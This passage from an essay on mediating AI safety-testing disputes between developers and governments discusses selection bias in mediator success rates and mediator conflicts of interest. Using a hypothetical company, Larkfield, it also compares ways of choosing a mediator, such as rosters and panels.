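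The mediator's best tool is proposing terms, which requires no power over either side. She might spend the first two weeks carrying messages and finding out whether the parties mean the same thing by "testing". When the specialists have results, she could propose a package, such as 45 days of testing with limited early access. If both sides are changing their positions, mentioning the report would probably do harm. If one side has stopped replying, she could reasonably remind it what the report must contain.

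### Why success rates mislead

Mediators don't get a random sample of disputes. Parties that can settle by themselves usually do, so a mediator's record may look poor even if she helps in every case. Suppose there are 200 disputes, half easy and half hard, and most of the hard ones get a mediator:

| | Settled without a mediator | Settled with a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
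| Hard disputes | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All disputes | 68 of 100 (68%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The mediators improve the odds in both groups, yet their overall success rate is 18 percentage points lower.

The selection of cases can make mediators look better or worse than they are. In a summary of his research, Svensson reports that the parties to civil wars accept mediation only in the most costly conflicts, which would make mediators look worse. He found no such pattern in conflicts between states. But insiders tend to choose the easiest conflicts, so their good record partly reflects their choice of cases. Kydd cites an estimate by Barbara Walter that governments and rebels are 39 percent more likely to bargain successfully when they have a mediator. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the mediated cases differed from the others.

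Comparisons between mediation styles have the same problem, because a mediator may start applying pressure only after gentler methods have failed. Random assignment avoids this problem, which is the main reason to take small experiments seriously despite their artificial settings.

A government will probably appoint its first AI mediators after ordinary talks have broken down, as they did between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so only one success in the first five mediations would be weak evidence against mediation. A ministry with many smaller disputes, such as arguments over how much detail a safety report needs, could learn more by offering a mediator in half of them, chosen at random.

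### Who understands AI and has no stake in it?

Kydd's argument implies that good mediators are rare. The ideal mediator sympathises with the party she is trying to persuade and knows a lot about its opponent, but people who know an opponent well often come to share its views. Haig's long experience with British officials helped him judge that Britain would fight, but it also gave Argentina a reason not to trust him.

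Expertise in advanced AI raises the same difficulty, because many people acquire it by working for a developer. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that diplomats who know a conflict and its participants well are more effective, partly because combatants have reasons to mislead them. A mediator who has never trained or tested a model would struggle to tell whether Larkfield really needs three weeks to repeat a test.

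A candidate for mediator might have left Larkfield because she thought it tested too little. The ministry would probably believe her if she said the company would rather go to court than accept 60 days, since she understands the company and shares the ministry's concerns. But Larkfield might not let her into the building. If she still owned its shares, she would lose money from a long delay. She could sell the shares, but she would find it harder to give up friendships with former colleagues or a grudge against her old manager.

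A testing organisation that earns a third of its income from Larkfield has a reason not to upset the company. The parties could pay equal amounts into a fund before the talks begin, so that neither can withhold money after a bad finding. This wouldn't help much if the organisation expected Larkfield to hire it again next year, so the mandate could also bar the mediator and her specialists from working for either side for, say, two years afterwards.

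Dependence on access is harder to notice because no money changes hands. Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model, and an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may be refused next time. A legal right of access would be the best protection. Without one, the mandate could at least guarantee access for the whole 60 days and require the engineer to report any refusal.

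Kydd's argument for biased mediators doesn't excuse these financial ties, because his mediator is believable when the party she addresses knows what she wants. A hidden payment does nothing for her credibility, and once the parties discover it, they will doubt what she has told them. A mediator with known opinions but no material interest still meets the four-part test's standard of impartiality.

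### Who should choose the mediator?

The minister appointed the engineer in the Larkfield dispute, just as the AI Office appointed the chairs of the European code. Even if Larkfield accepts her, she may hope the minister will appoint her again. There are several other ways to choose a mediator, but AI disputes have had too few mediators for anyone to compare the results.

| Method | Main advantage | Main risk |
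|---|---|---|
| Joint consent | Both sides have a reason to give her access | Each side vetoes anyone who knows its opponent well, or uses the choice to delay |
| Choice from a roster | Someone can check experience and financial ties in advance | Whoever writes the list controls the choice, and technical knowledge goes out of date |
| Appointment by the recipient | It is quick, and neither side can block it | She looks like the recipient's agent |
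| A pair or panel | Each side has someone it believes | The members act as advocates or disagree about the report |

In a small dispute, the parties could choose a mediator from a roster by consent. They would receive seven names and take turns crossing them out until one was left, which would take a day. Each side would remove the people it trusted least, so the remaining candidate would probably be acceptable to both sides but not close to either. That would help the mediator gain access but, if Kydd is right, make them less effective at delivering unwelcome news.

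For a dispute as serious as Larkfield's, a panel like Canada's labour boards, where two nominees choose a chair, looks better. Larkfield's nominee could tell the company that the ministry was not bluffing, and the ministry's nominee could tell the ministry the same about Larkfield. Svensson thinks coalitions of biased and neutral mediators can be effective, though he offers this as a possibility, not a tested result.

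Both nominees on the panel should disclose their ties and have no financial stake in the outcome. If they can't agree on a chair within a week, someone outside the dispute, such as a senior judge, should pick one from a roster. The nominees will learn things in private meetings that their own side would want to know, so the mandate should forbid them to pass on anything without permission. The chair should write the report alone, with space for each nominee to add a page of disagreement. Otherwise the three may spend the last week of the talks negotiating over the wording.
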